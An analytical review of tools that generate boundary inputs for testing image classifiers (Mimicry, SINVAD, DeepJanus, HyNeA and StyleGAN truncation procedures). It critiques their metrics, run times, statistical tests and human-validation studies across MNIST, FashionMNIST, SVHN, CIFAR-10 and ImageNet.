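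For Mimicry, Weißl and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 for each of the three simpler datasets. They used existing generators for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a larger model, StyleGAN-XL, for ImageNet. SINVAD used the variational autoencoders that its developers had released. As in most such comparisons, the results therefore reflect the generators as well as the search methods. Mimicry also generated its own starting images, while the other tools started from randomly selected dataset images.

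### Distance from the boundary

Mimicry's images had a lower boundary distance than those of both other tools on every dataset. The "up to 25×" advantage in the paper's abstract is the largest ratio in any comparison. The paper's one-tailed Mann–Whitney tests give a better idea of the usual difference. They rank the images from two tools together and check whether Mimicry's tend to rank closer to the boundary.

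If each tool supplied its full 100 images, the p-values also imply how often a random Mimicry image is closer than a random image from the other tool, with 50 per cent meaning no difference.

| Dataset | p-value against SINVAD | Implied share | p-value against DeepJanus | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.283 | 52% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 71% |
| FashionMNIST | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 70% | 0.005 | 61% |
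| SVHN | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 73% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 97% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 77% | – | – |

On MNIST, Mimicry and SINVAD are practically level. The advantage is clear on FashionMNIST and SVHN and overwhelming on CIFAR-10.

The measure suits Mimicry, however. Mimicry's first objective is nearly the same as the boundary distance, except when other classes have substantial probabilities. SINVAD and DeepJanus have other goals, and their objectives don't reward more equal probabilities once they have crossed the boundary. The experiment therefore shows that a tool that aims for equal probabilities gets closer to them than tools with other aims. If Weißl and colleagues had measured the distance from the seed instead, SINVAD would have had the advantage.

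Refining SINVAD's results by bisection would have made the comparison fairer and taken only ten to twenty queries per image. Any remaining difference would then better reflect the two generators and the directions each tool explores.

SINVAD also stopped early on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two datasets with photographs. It makes smaller changes when it isn't progressing and eventually stops, which on these datasets happened after the fewest queries its rules allow. Weißl and colleagues see this as a loss of control over complex images, which is a fair criticism of the tool as released. But stopping early also means that Mimicry's largest lead, on CIFAR-10, comes from comparing a long search with a very short one. Restarting SINVAD from new seeds until it had used as many queries as Mimicry would have shown how much of the lead was due to the stopping rule.

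### Whether the source class is still involved

A boundary input for the class "5" should lie on a boundary of that class. The escape ratio is the share of images whose source class is no longer among the classifier's two most probable classes, so a lower ratio is better.

| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
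| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – |

Mimicry's strongest result is that only 7 of its 100 ImageNet images escaped, compared with 59 of SINVAD's. Testers learn little about the boundary they wanted to examine from an image that has escaped, no matter how evenly the classifier divides its confidence.

The numbers also show that images like the fourth in the earlier table, where a third class holds nearly all the confidence, were rare. They do not rule out the 0.30 and 0.30 case, because the source class is still in the top two there.

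Like the boundary distance, the escape ratio partly follows from the objectives. Mimicry's first objective always includes the source class. SINVAD's untargeted search only requires the classifier to predict some other class, and with 1,000 classes, many can score higher than the source class at once. A tester using SINVAD could discard the escaped images and search again, but this would take more queries.

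### How many target classes the tools reached

Label coverage measures how evenly a tool's images spread over the possible target classes. Weißl and colleagues compare the actual distribution of targets with a uniform one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They give a score of 1 to a perfectly even spread and 0 to images that all share one target. The distance is 0 for identical distributions, so the score is presumably one minus the distance.

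This measure is a poor fit for class labels because it depends on the order of the classes. Suppose there are nine possible targets and every image has the same one. If that target is first in the list, the distance is 8/9 and the score is 0.11. If it is fifth, the distance is 4/9 and the score is 0.56. The scores differ even though the two sets of images are equally uniform and the order of classes such as "trouser" and "sandal" in a dataset is arbitrary.

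DeepJanus had the best coverage on MNIST, while Mimicry did better than DeepJanus on SVHN and better than SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's summary that Mimicry significantly outperforms the other tools in label coverage is too broad. Its one-tailed p-values are above 0.98 against both tools on MNIST and against SINVAD on FashionMNIST, which suggests that the other tools did better in those comparisons.

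Even these p-values are hard to interpret. A coverage score describes a set of images, so ten source classes would give ten scores per tool. The smallest possible p-value for two groups of ten is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the paper reports 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for ImageNet. The test must have used values for individual images, perhaps the class numbers, in which case it did not test coverage.

High coverage is not always desirable. Weißl and colleagues note that a 7 has sensible boundaries with 1 and 5 but probably none with 8, and that adding noise to images can raise coverage by producing arbitrary answers. Coverage is therefore most useful alongside the escape ratio. On ImageNet, Mimicry did better than SINVAD on both measures.

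### Sharp changes and blurred ones

Weißl and colleagues also wanted to know whether a tool had changed the content of an image or merely blurred it. They subtracted the seed from the final image and applied a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and responds strongly to edges. The variance of the filter's output is high if the difference contains sharp edges and low if it is smooth.

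Against SINVAD, Mimicry's advantage was small on MNIST, not significant on FashionMNIST and very large on the other datasets. For ImageNet, the p-value is 1.3 × 10⁻³⁴, about the lowest this test can give for two groups of 100 without ties. Nearly every Mimicry image must therefore have scored higher than every SINVAD image. This agrees with the examples on the project page, where SINVAD blurs photographs and Mimicry changes their structure.

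DeepJanus scored higher than Mimicry on all three datasets it could handle, with p-values close to 1. Weißl and colleagues attribute this to DeepJanus's drawing method, which makes pixels either black or white, creating hard edges even where the shape has barely changed. DeepJanus therefore scores higher on this measure for a reason unrelated to the quality of its tests.

More generally, the score can help to detect blur, but a higher value does not mean a better boundary input. Random pixel noise would score very well because it contains sharp differences everywhere, although it is of no use for this kind of testing. An image that differs only slightly from the seed scores badly, even if a slight change is what the tool is meant to produce.

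### Run time

Mimicry is much slower than SINVAD. The times below are average seconds per boundary input, scaled to 15,000 iterations. The last two columns give the size of each generator.

| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus | Mimicry's generator, parameters | SINVAD's generator, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79 | 3 | 4 | 21 million | 4 million |
| FashionMNIST | 77 | 3 | 8 | 21 million | 4 million |
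| SVHN | 78 | 4 | 105 | 21 million | 13 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 81 | 5 | – | 20 million | 83 million |
| ImageNet | 413 | 8 | – | 158 million | 79 million |

At these rates, Mimicry takes a little over two hours to generate 100 boundary inputs on MNIST and more than eleven on ImageNet. Its times hardly vary between searches. DeepJanus's times vary widely on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 258 seconds, because some of its edits have no effect unless the traced outline contains particular patterns.

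Generator size does not explain why Mimicry took longer than SINVAD. On CIFAR-10, SINVAD's generator is four times as large as Mimicry's, yet SINVAD took one sixteenth of the time. Early stopping may account for part of the difference. Scaling to 15,000 iterations should have removed its effect, but Weißl and colleagues still cite it to explain why SINVAD's times vary. In later experiments by Duan and colleagues, where both tools produced the same number of images, Mimicry took only about three times as long as SINVAD.

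Mimicry may also need far fewer than 15,000 queries. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, which shares several authors with the Mimicry paper, refers to a convergence study in which most of the improvement came within the first 20 generations, or about 2,100 queries. Stopping there would reduce the time to roughly 11 seconds on MNIST and 58 seconds on ImageNet. The final images would be somewhat further from equal confidence, but for many purposes a margin of 0.02 is as useful as one of 0.001.

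### Why the blends drift back towards swaps

To see how Mimicry sets the layer weights, Weißl and colleagues collected the weights of all the final images. With both objectives active, many weights had moved towards the extremes of the range. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment without the novelty objective, the weights spread more evenly. They conclude that the novelty objective makes the blends resemble ordinary style mixing, in which each layer comes from one image or the other.

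The novelty objective rewards distance between lists of weights, and the greatest distances in the cube of possible weights are between its corners, where every weight is 0 or 1. On the scale of the novelty formula, two lists of random weights between 0 and 1 are typically about 0.41 apart, compared with about 0.71 for two random corners. The objective therefore pushes the population towards the corners, which are the layer swaps of the 2024 version.

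This partly defeats the purpose of adjustable weights. A weight of 0.97 still allows fine adjustments that a swap does not, so the method keeps some of its precision. But neighbouring layers may then receive codes from different images with hardly any blending. This is a particular concern on CIFAR-10, where the generator probably had no training on mixed codes and may produce poor images from them.

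A novelty objective that compared images, or the classifier's probabilities, would encourage variety without favouring the corners. Weißl and colleagues analysed only the weights, so their analysis cannot show whether the search would have found better boundary inputs without the novelty objective.

On CIFAR-10, some coarse layers tended towards low weights. If these weights are the *k* in the blending formula, these coarse layers came mainly from the target image, which would give the final picture much of the target's shape. The weights were also more spread out on complex datasets than on simple ones, except on CIFAR-10. Weißl and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign of more finely graded blending, but the generators also differ between datasets, so the cause is uncertain.

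### The same blending with different objectives

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* partly tests how much Mimicry's results depend on its objectives. It introduces HyNeA, a tool that adjusts a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. For comparison, the authors reran Mimicry after replacing its objectives with HyNeA's two, which reward a high probability for the target class and a small pixel difference from the seed. Mimicry had a population of 100 and ran for 25 generations, which allowed at most 2,700 queries per image.

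The test used ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers. Here, an image escapes if the classifier assigns it to a class other than the two it rated most probable for the seed.

| Classifier | Share of images with a changed answer | Escape ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| ViT-L-16 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The escape ratio of 0.52 for WideResNet-50 is not comparable with the earlier 0.07, because the definition of an escape, the budget, the objectives and some of the classes changed. If the classifier's answer moves to a third class while the source class stays second, the image counts as an escape only under the new definition. The variation between classifiers is more informative, because the earlier experiment tested only one architecture. With the same method and definition, one network's escape ratio was more than four times another's.

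Mimicry's images did not stay similar to their seeds, although the optimisation rewarded similarity. On a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, where 1 means identical, they averaged about 0.2, while HyNeA's averaged between 0.74 and 0.78. This may be because Mimicry blends two unrelated photographs with different backgrounds and compositions, so few mixtures both change the classifier's answer and resemble the seed. HyNeA also needed only about 25 queries per image, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. Unlike Mimicry, however, it needs access to the classifier's internals to calculate how each change affects the output.

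On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Mimicry changed the classifier's answer for only 1 per cent of images. The classifier checked faces for attributes such as eyeglasses or a smile, but the generator could not produce a face with a requested attribute, so Mimicry had no suitable second image to blend in. If neither face wears glasses, adjusting the layer weights is unlikely to add them.

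## Truncation and the choice of starting images

Mimicry generates its own seed images. Weißl and colleagues discard any that the classifier misclassifies, but a malformed image can still pass this check. Merabishvili and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the 2025 version of Mimicry, studied whether truncation produces better seeds and whether truncation alone can move an image across a decision boundary.

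### How truncation changes a code

Truncation replaces StyleGAN's intermediate code *w* with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average code and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that one of the 512 numbers in the code averages 0.2 and is 1.4 for a particular seed. With ψ = 0.5, it becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8. For a second seed with a value of −0.8, it becomes −0.3. The two seeds differed by 2.2 before truncation and differ by 1.1 afterwards. The same holds for every pair of codes: ψ = 0.5 halves the distance between them, so the images become more alike. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every seed has the same code.

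Truncation also tends to make the images look better. Karras and colleagues explain that a generator learns rare kinds of image badly because the training data contains few examples of them. Moving a latent code towards the average usually takes it out of the regions that produce such images. When they lowered ψ to 0 on their face generator, every face turned into the same average face, apparently without visible flaws on the way. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) shows that truncation removes nearly all visible errors from generated faces, such as flower-like patches on the head.

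The name comes from the "truncation trick" in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which redrew any number in the random vector *z* that exceeded a threshold. StyleGAN's version compresses the codes without cutting anything off.

Truncation can greatly reduce variety. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023), truncation at ψ = 0.5 raised a StyleGAN2 generator's Fréchet inception distance from about 37 to about 81. This distance rises when images are less varied or look worse. In *Self-Distilled StyleGAN* (2022), truncation pulled all the generated parrots towards one average parrot, which gave them greenish feathers.

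Truncation causes a further problem in a generator for several classes, because it pulls images toward an overall average that belongs to none of them. In *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs*, Dobler, Hübscher and colleagues (2022) generated flower paintings and found that the flowers gradually disappeared as they lowered ψ. Giving each class its own average solved this.

Merabishvili and colleagues describe w̄ as a running average, and StyleGAN2's standard code keeps a single average for all classes. If they used that average, truncating an image of a 5 would make it more typical of the generator's overall output but less distinctly a 5. This would explain how truncation can change the classifier's prediction even without blending in a 6.

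### Mixing truncated codes

The first of the study's two procedures, truncation-assisted style mixing, simplifies the 2025 version of Mimicry:

1. The generator makes a seed without truncation. The classifier must give it the source class with a high enough probability and margin.
2. The procedure selects the most probable other classes as rivals.
3. It truncates the seed's code and a rival's code with the same ψ.
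4. It blends chosen style layers of the two codes with a single weight λ, and uses bisection to look for the smallest λ at which the classifier no longer gives the source class.
5. It keeps the result if the mixed image is similar enough to the truncated seed. Otherwise it tries the next rival.

The similarity rule requires a structural similarity of 0.95 and sets a pixel-distance threshold of 0.2. If that distance is relative to the seed's norm, the rule is much stricter than the limit of 1.2 in the 2024 version of Mimicry.

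One weight replaces the separate weight for each layer, so a search takes a few queries instead of thousands, but it explores only a single line for each rival. Although each search aims at a rival, any class other than the source counts as a success.

Truncation also makes the similarity rule easier to satisfy, for a reason unrelated to the classifier. It moves both codes towards the same average, so at ψ = 0.5 the path from seed to rival is half as long and a given λ changes the code half as much.

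### Lowering ψ until the answer changes

The second procedure, first-flip search, keeps the random vector *z* fixed and lowers ψ step by step until the predicted label changes, without using a second image. For example, if the label is 5 at ψ = 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and 6 at 0.7, the search returns the image at 0.7. The change lies between 0.8 and 0.7, and bisection could narrow that interval.

In one MNIST example, the untruncated digit was too malformed for the annotators to accept, although the classifier gave it the intended class. When the search applied truncation at ψ = 0.55, the annotators accepted the digit but the classifier misclassified it.

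First-flip search has only one direction for each seed. With a single average for all classes, every path leads towards the same image, so the search cannot target a particular rival class. It is likely to favour the classes that the average image resembles.

Truncating towards a separate average for each class would make the test more informative. A 5 would then move towards a typical 5, so a change in the classifier's answer would be much more likely to be an error. Merabishvili and colleagues did not try this.

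### Rescuing rejected seeds

With adaptive truncation, the mixing procedure retries a seed that fails the first check instead of discarding it. It lowers ψ through 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 until the image passes. Suppose the check requires a probability of 0.80. A scrawled 5 fails with 0.62, and its version at ψ = 0.95 fails with 0.74. At ψ = 0.90 the probability rises to 0.83, and the search can start from that image.

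Merabishvili and colleagues report that rescued seeds tend to lie close to a decision boundary. The procedure makes this likely because it stops at the first level that passes, so many rescued seeds will have only just met the requirements. In the 2024 Mimicry experiments, too, less confidently classified seeds produced far more close pairs.

On MNIST, 12 of the 15 faults that adaptive truncation found came from rescued seeds. Adaptive truncation is therefore an efficient way to find faults, but it adds borderline images to the sample by design, so it gives a poor estimate of how easily a typical image changes class.

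### The experiment

The study used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with StyleGAN2 generators from the earlier Mimicry work. The classifiers were small convolutional networks for the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Merabishvili and colleagues tested mixing without truncation, with fixed truncation at five levels from 0.9 to 0.5, and with adaptive truncation. They did not go below 0.5 because variety had already fallen sharply. They ran each setting until it had produced 25 boundary cases, all images that the classifier no longer assigned to the source class.

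Two annotators saw each image with its source class name and answered yes or no to whether it was a valid example of that class. "Valid" in this study therefore means that the image preserves its label. The annotators did not know which procedure or truncation level had produced each image, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

| Dataset | Procedure | Seeds tried | Valid, out of 25 | Reported "fault rate" |
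|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 504 | 11 | 2.2% |
| MNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 4.4% |
| MNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 3.8% |
| MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 161 | 15 | 9.3% |
| MNIST | First-flip | 499 | 19 | 3.8% |
| FashionMNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 431 | 23 | 5.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 6.1% |
| FashionMNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 526 | 25 | 4.8% |
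| FashionMNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 169 | 22 | 13.0% |
| FashionMNIST | First-flip | 93 | 25 | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, no truncation | 275 | 13 | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, adaptive | 255 | 13 | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-flip | 266 | 16 | 6.0% |

The fault detection rates in the last column are the number of valid cases divided by the number of seeds tried. For MNIST without truncation, 11 ÷ 504 is 2.2 per cent, or about one fault for every 46 seeds. Merabishvili and colleagues define the rate differently, as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong. By that definition every entry would be 100 per cent, because the classifier had already assigned all 25 images to a class other than the source class. The printed rates measure how productive a procedure is and do not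 estimate how often the classifier errs.

The paper describes 20 seeds per class for MNIST and FashionMNIST, or 200 per dataset, but one FashionMNIST setting used 718. The runs must have used extra seeds or counted some more than once.

### Does truncation make more cases valid?

On MNIST, the number of valid cases rose from 11 of 25 without truncation to 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. With so few images, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide: about 27 to 63 per cent without truncation and 61 to 91 per cent with it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference. However, ψ = 0.6 was the best of five fixed levels, and correcting for five comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.09.

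The other truncation levels make a real effect more plausible, since all five had more valid cases than the untruncated setting. They don't show that 0.6 is better than 0.5 or 0.8, which had 17 and 16 valid cases. On CIFAR-10, the number of valid cases rose from 13 to 17 at ψ = 0.6, which could easily be chance. FashionMNIST had little room for improvement, as 23 cases were already valid without truncation.

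Annotators may accept a doubtful digit as a 5 more readily when they see it labelled "5" than when they have to name it without a label. This could raise the share of digits judged valid in every setting, though it should not favour one level of truncation over another.

Truncation reduced variety, as expected. Merabishvili and colleagues measured variety with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. The average distance between valid MNIST images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. Adaptive truncation gave the highest average, 0.252, and this may be because the seeds it rescued were unusual images that needed only a little truncation. But each average comes from at most 25 images spread over ten classes, so small differences between averages mean little.

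### What adaptive truncation saves

Finding 25 boundary cases on MNIST took 161 seeds with adaptive truncation and 504 without truncation. If the seeds are independent, the number needed to find 25 cases has a standard error of about 20 per cent, so this difference is too large to be due to chance. The reduction on FashionMNIST, from 431 seeds to 169, is also clear.

On CIFAR-10, the number of seeds needed fell only from 275 to 255, well within the margin of error. Fixed truncation at ψ = 0.5 needed only 118. This may be because the path between truncated codes is shorter. A shorter path should help more on CIFAR-10, where the similarity threshold is probably harder to meet, than on MNIST, where ψ = 0.5 hardly reduced the number of seeds.

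Merabishvili and colleagues treat seeds per valid case as a measure of human effort, but people looked only at the boundary cases. On MNIST, annotators judged 25 images for each setting and found 15 valid with adaptive truncation and 20 valid at ψ = 0.6, so adaptive truncation required them to judge a third more images per valid case.

Using fewer seeds also does not always mean less computing. Each adaptive seed may need up to nine images before mixing begins, so 161 seeds could require 1,449 images for screening alone. A count of classifier queries would have shown whether the method needs less computing overall.

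### Which procedure finds more faults

The paper's abstract states that mixing detects faults at a higher rate than truncation alone. The FashionMNIST results contradict this, since first-flip search found 26.8 faults per 100 seeds and mixing found at most 13.0 in any setting. Later in the paper, Merabishvili and colleagues call first-flip the most efficient procedure for finding faults.

Whether style mixing beat first-flip search depended on the dataset and the truncation setting. The best mixing setting was ahead on MNIST, by 9.3 to 3.8 per cent, and on CIFAR-10, by 13.5 to 6.0 per cent. But the best setting was adaptive truncation on MNIST and ψ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and a tester would not have known this in advance. On CIFAR-10, mixing with adaptive truncation found slightly fewer faults per seed than first-flip search, and mixing without truncation did worse than first-flip search on all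 three datasets.

First-flip succeeded on FashionMNIST mainly because the classifier's prediction changed for more than a quarter of the seeds, compared with one in twenty on MNIST. The annotators accepted all 25 images. Shirts, coats and pullovers look alike at 28 × 28 pixels, so a small move towards the average garment may be enough to change the classifier's prediction. The published totals are not broken down by class, so nearly all 25 faults could be confusions between a few kinds of top.

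First-flip search is a good quick check of a new classifier because the tester chooses only a list of truncation levels, and each seed needs one image per level. Mixing takes more preparation because the tester must choose rivals, layers and a truncation level, but it lets the tester examine a particular confusion, such as that between coats and shirts.

Merabishvili and colleagues suggest sorting the seeds with first-flip search and then exploring the promising ones with mixing. They also observed that truncation sometimes raises the probability of a rival class that was negligible at ψ = 1, but they did not measure how often. This effect could help with seeds that the classifier labels with full confidence, for which the 2024 version of Mimicry had no useful second-choice class to target.

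## What people see in the generated images

The classifier's output alone cannot show whether a boundary input is a fault. For a boundary input between 5 and 6, that depends on what people see and on which side of the boundary the image lies:

| What people see | Classifier answers 5 | Classifier answers 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly a 5, the source class | Correct | Fault |
| Clearly a 6, the target class | Fault | Correct |
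| Neither one clearly | No fault | No fault |

The last row covers digits that could pass for either class, as well as scribbles. It excludes images that people clearly read as an 8, because then both answers are wrong.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Merabishvili and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about the source class, so their results don't show whether the annotators would have accepted the same image as a 6. Other researchers let people choose among all the classes or rate how much an image resembles each of two classes.

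### SINVAD's confusing digits

To test whether SINVAD searches among realistic images, Kang and colleagues measured how confusing the images were, rather than asking people how realistic they looked. They reasoned that a search through raw pixels can change the classifier's output without changing the digit, whereas a search confined to realistic digits has to make the digit itself ambiguous. This assumes that the classifier handles realistic digits well. Otherwise, the search may find a perfectly clear digit that the classifier gets wrong.

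The study used MNIST and EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. Kang and colleagues left out FashionMNIST because it is hard to imagine a picture that could be either a sneaker or a T-shirt. For each dataset, they ran SINVAD on 100 seeds. The classifier's two most probable classes for each resulting image became the source and target classes. Two pixel-based methods then searched for the same boundary from the same seed. One was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The other was Carlini and Wagner's attack, which optimises the alteration to keep it small. Including the seeds, this gave 400 images per dataset.

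About 300 crowd workers per dataset each saw 33 images: ten from each method and three real ones. Each generated image therefore received about 30 ratings. The workers rated how much an image resembled the source class and how much it resembled the target class, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Kang and colleagues combined the two ratings into one number:

confusion score = 5 − |target rating − source rating|

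Suppose the source class is 7 and the target class is 9. A worker who gives an image 5 for "7" and 1 for "9" is sure it is a 7, and the confusion score is 5 − 4 = 1. If the ratings are 4 and 2, the score is 3. If both are 3, the score is 5, the maximum.

Among the four images that shared a seed, SINVAD's was the most confusing in 55 per cent of comparisons on MNIST and 58 per cent on EMNIST, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. FGSM produced the second most confusing images overall. Cliff's delta for SINVAD's lead over FGSM was 0.26 on MNIST and 0.30 on EMNIST. This means that a random SINVAD score was higher than a random FGSM score about 63 per cent of the time on MNIST and 65 per cent on EMNIST, counting ties as half. The two sets of scores therefore overlap considerably.

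A scribble that resembles neither class would get two ratings of 1 and a confusion score of 5. To detect such scribbles, Kang and colleagues also added the two ratings together. A clear 7 would total 6 (5 + 1), and a scribble would total 2. SINVAD's images averaged 6.12 on MNIST and 6.55 on EMNIST, against 6.24 and 6.44 for real images, so few of them can have been scribbles. Workers also took slightly longer over SINVAD's images than over real ones (7.2 seconds against 6.1 on MNIST), but the difference from FGSM was tiny and, on EMNIST, not statistically significant.

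These results support the claim that SINVAD changes digits in ways that are meaningful to people. They also make SINVAD look less useful for finding faults, because an image that people rate as resembling a 7 and a 9 equally has no clear correct class. Workers rated the pixel-based images as closer to their seeds, so more of them were probably faults, although of a kind that cameras and handwriting rarely produce. The study does not give a fault rate for any method, because the workers rated resemblance and did not have to choose a class.

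### How often the original class survives

Riccio and Tonella's comparison of test generators comes closer to counting faults. In it, 220 crowd workers judged images from five tools, with two workers per image. The classifier had misclassified every image, so a valid image that kept its original class was a fault.

Searching a generator's codes does not inevitably change the class, despite SINVAD's low rates of label preservation. Feature Perturbations, a second tool in the comparison, uses a GAN and alters the output of the generator's first layers. On MNIST it did no better than SINVAD, preserving 54 per cent of labels, but on SVHN it preserved 46 per cent, against SINVAD's 9. On ImageNet, workers recognised all 20 of its images and saw the original class, pizza, in every one. Riccio and Tonella point out that Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal activity within the range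 observed in training, while SINVAD does not.

The two workers agreed on the validity of only half of the 20 ImageNet images from SINVAD, and judged 60 per cent of that half valid. This version of SINVAD used BigGAN, a large image generator, instead of a variational autoencoder, so a better generator alone did not guarantee recognisable pictures.

Some images may have lost their labels for reasons that have little to do with the tools. Only 50 per cent of DLFuzz's valid SVHN images kept their label, compared with 99 per cent on MNIST. DLFuzz adds faint noise, which is unlikely to make a person read a 5 as another digit. The workers more likely had trouble reading the blurry house numbers themselves. Showing them the unaltered seeds would have shown whether this was the cause.

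### Two versions of Mimicry, 95 and 46 per cent

The human studies of Mimicry seem to contradict each other. For the 2024 version, Abdellatif and colleagues' raters assigned about 65 per cent of a sample of images to the source class, and 95 per cent of the MNIST images in the comparison with DeepJanus. For the 2025 version, raters chose the source class in only 46 per cent of MNIST cases and the target class in 42 per cent.

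Weißl and colleagues tested the 2025 version on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. They recruited 30 people for each dataset and kept about 20, after discarding those who failed an attention check. The participants first looked at pictures from the original dataset. They then saw ten generated images from each tool and ticked every class they recognised, or "not applicable" if they recognised none. The table gives the average shares:

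| Dataset | Tool | Source class | Target class | Any class of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 83% |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| FashionMNIST | SINVAD | 27% | 21% | 76% |
| FashionMNIST | DeepJanus | 27% | 21% | 82% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 13% | 23% | 67% |
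| SVHN | DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 26% | 12% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 71% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 24% | 6% | 71% |

The results differ, at 95 and 46 per cent, mainly because the 2024 version searches for a small change, while the 2025 version searches for equal confidence, however much the digit changes. If the classifier distinguishes digits roughly as people do, people should disagree about images to which it gives equal probabilities. A tester would therefore expect a split of 46 to 42 from a good classifier, and a result of 95 per cent would have been more worrying.

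The raters and classifiers also differed, and only the 2024 study had people check the seeds. DeepJanus and SINVAD also appear in Riccio and Tonella's comparison, so their results give a rough idea of how much such differences matter. Matching that study's method means dividing the source share by the share of images in which people recognised any class. On MNIST, this gives 83 per cent for DeepJanus and 46 per cent for SINVAD, against 93 and 58 per cent in the earlier comparison. Conditions other than the tool's aim may therefore account for about ten points, much less than the gap between the two Mimicry studies.

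Every 2024 success changed the classifier's answer, so the classifier is wrong whenever people still see the source class. The 2025 images may lie on either side of the boundary, and the table does not match the raters' answers with the classifier's, so it does not show which images were faults. The classifier may have been right about some images that people saw as the source class and wrong about some that they saw as the target class.

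Weißl and colleagues define boundary preservation as the sum of the source and target shares, which is 88 per cent for Mimicry on MNIST. Two very different sets of images could produce this figure. Every image could be a cross between two digits that divides raters evenly, or half the images could be plain 5s and half plain 6s. The first set would show that the classifier's uncertainty matches people's, and the second that it is uncertain about digits everyone can read. Raters could tick more than one class, so the share who ticked both would have helped to separate these cases, but the table does not include it.

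Small differences in the table also mean little because each row covers only ten images. A single image that everyone labels the same way shifts a share by ten percentage points, which is the whole difference between Mimicry and SINVAD in the source column for MNIST. According to the paper's summary, ImageNet is the only exception to Mimicry's lead, but DeepJanus kept more source labels than Mimicry on both MNIST and SVHN.

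### ImageNet images that look like neither class

On ImageNet, Mimicry's search was meant to place each image between a source class and a target class, but raters usually saw neither. They saw the source class in 19 per cent of cases and the target class in 6 per cent, although they recognised some class in 71 per cent. The classifier still ranked the source class among its two most probable classes for 93 of Mimicry's 100 ImageNet images.

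The target share is about what guessing would produce. If raters who named a class had picked one of the ten at random, each class would have received about 7 per cent. The source share is clearly above that level, so some trace of the seed survived, but the table does not show that people could see what Mimicry had blended in.

Some of the lost labels may be due to the test rather than the images. The ten classes include great white sharks and tiger sharks, electric rays and stingrays, and cocks and hens. If a rater mistakes one kind of shark for the other, the image counts as having lost its label, even if it is a good picture. The classifier also had 1,000 classes, so if some targets were outside the ten offered to raters, raters could not choose them. SINVAD's images, which are mostly blurred photographs, kept their source label in only 24 per cent of cases. Without results for unaltered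 photographs, nobody can tell how much of the loss is due to blending and how much to the difficulty of telling the classes apart.

Weißl and colleagues suspect that blurring leaves enough of a photograph for people to identify the animal, while mixing features of two classes can create objects nobody has seen before. Such pictures are still boundary inputs under the definition based on class probabilities. But a tester cannot use them to judge whether the boundary between two species is in the right place, because people see neither species in them. A picture could reveal a fault if people agreed that it showed a third class, such as a goldfish, and the classifier gave another answer. The 71 per cent is not evidence of such agreement, because an image counts as fully recognised even if people give ten different answers.

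It is therefore better to describe the ImageNet results as inputs at the classifier's boundary, without implying that they lie on a boundary between two kinds of animal. There is a stronger case for describing the MNIST images as lying both at the classifier's boundary and on a boundary between two digits.

### Images made to be ambiguous

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) distinguishes between an input being truly ambiguous and its lying on a decision boundary. An input is truly ambiguous if more than one class has a real chance of being correct, regardless of any classifier's output. A decision boundary is specific to one classifier, and an input on it may be ambiguous, clear or invalid.

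Testers can use ambiguous images to judge where a boundary should be. If a band of these images separates the 5s from the 6s, a good classifier's boundary should pass through that band. If part of the boundary lies outside it, the images between the boundary and the band are clear digits that the classifier gets wrong.

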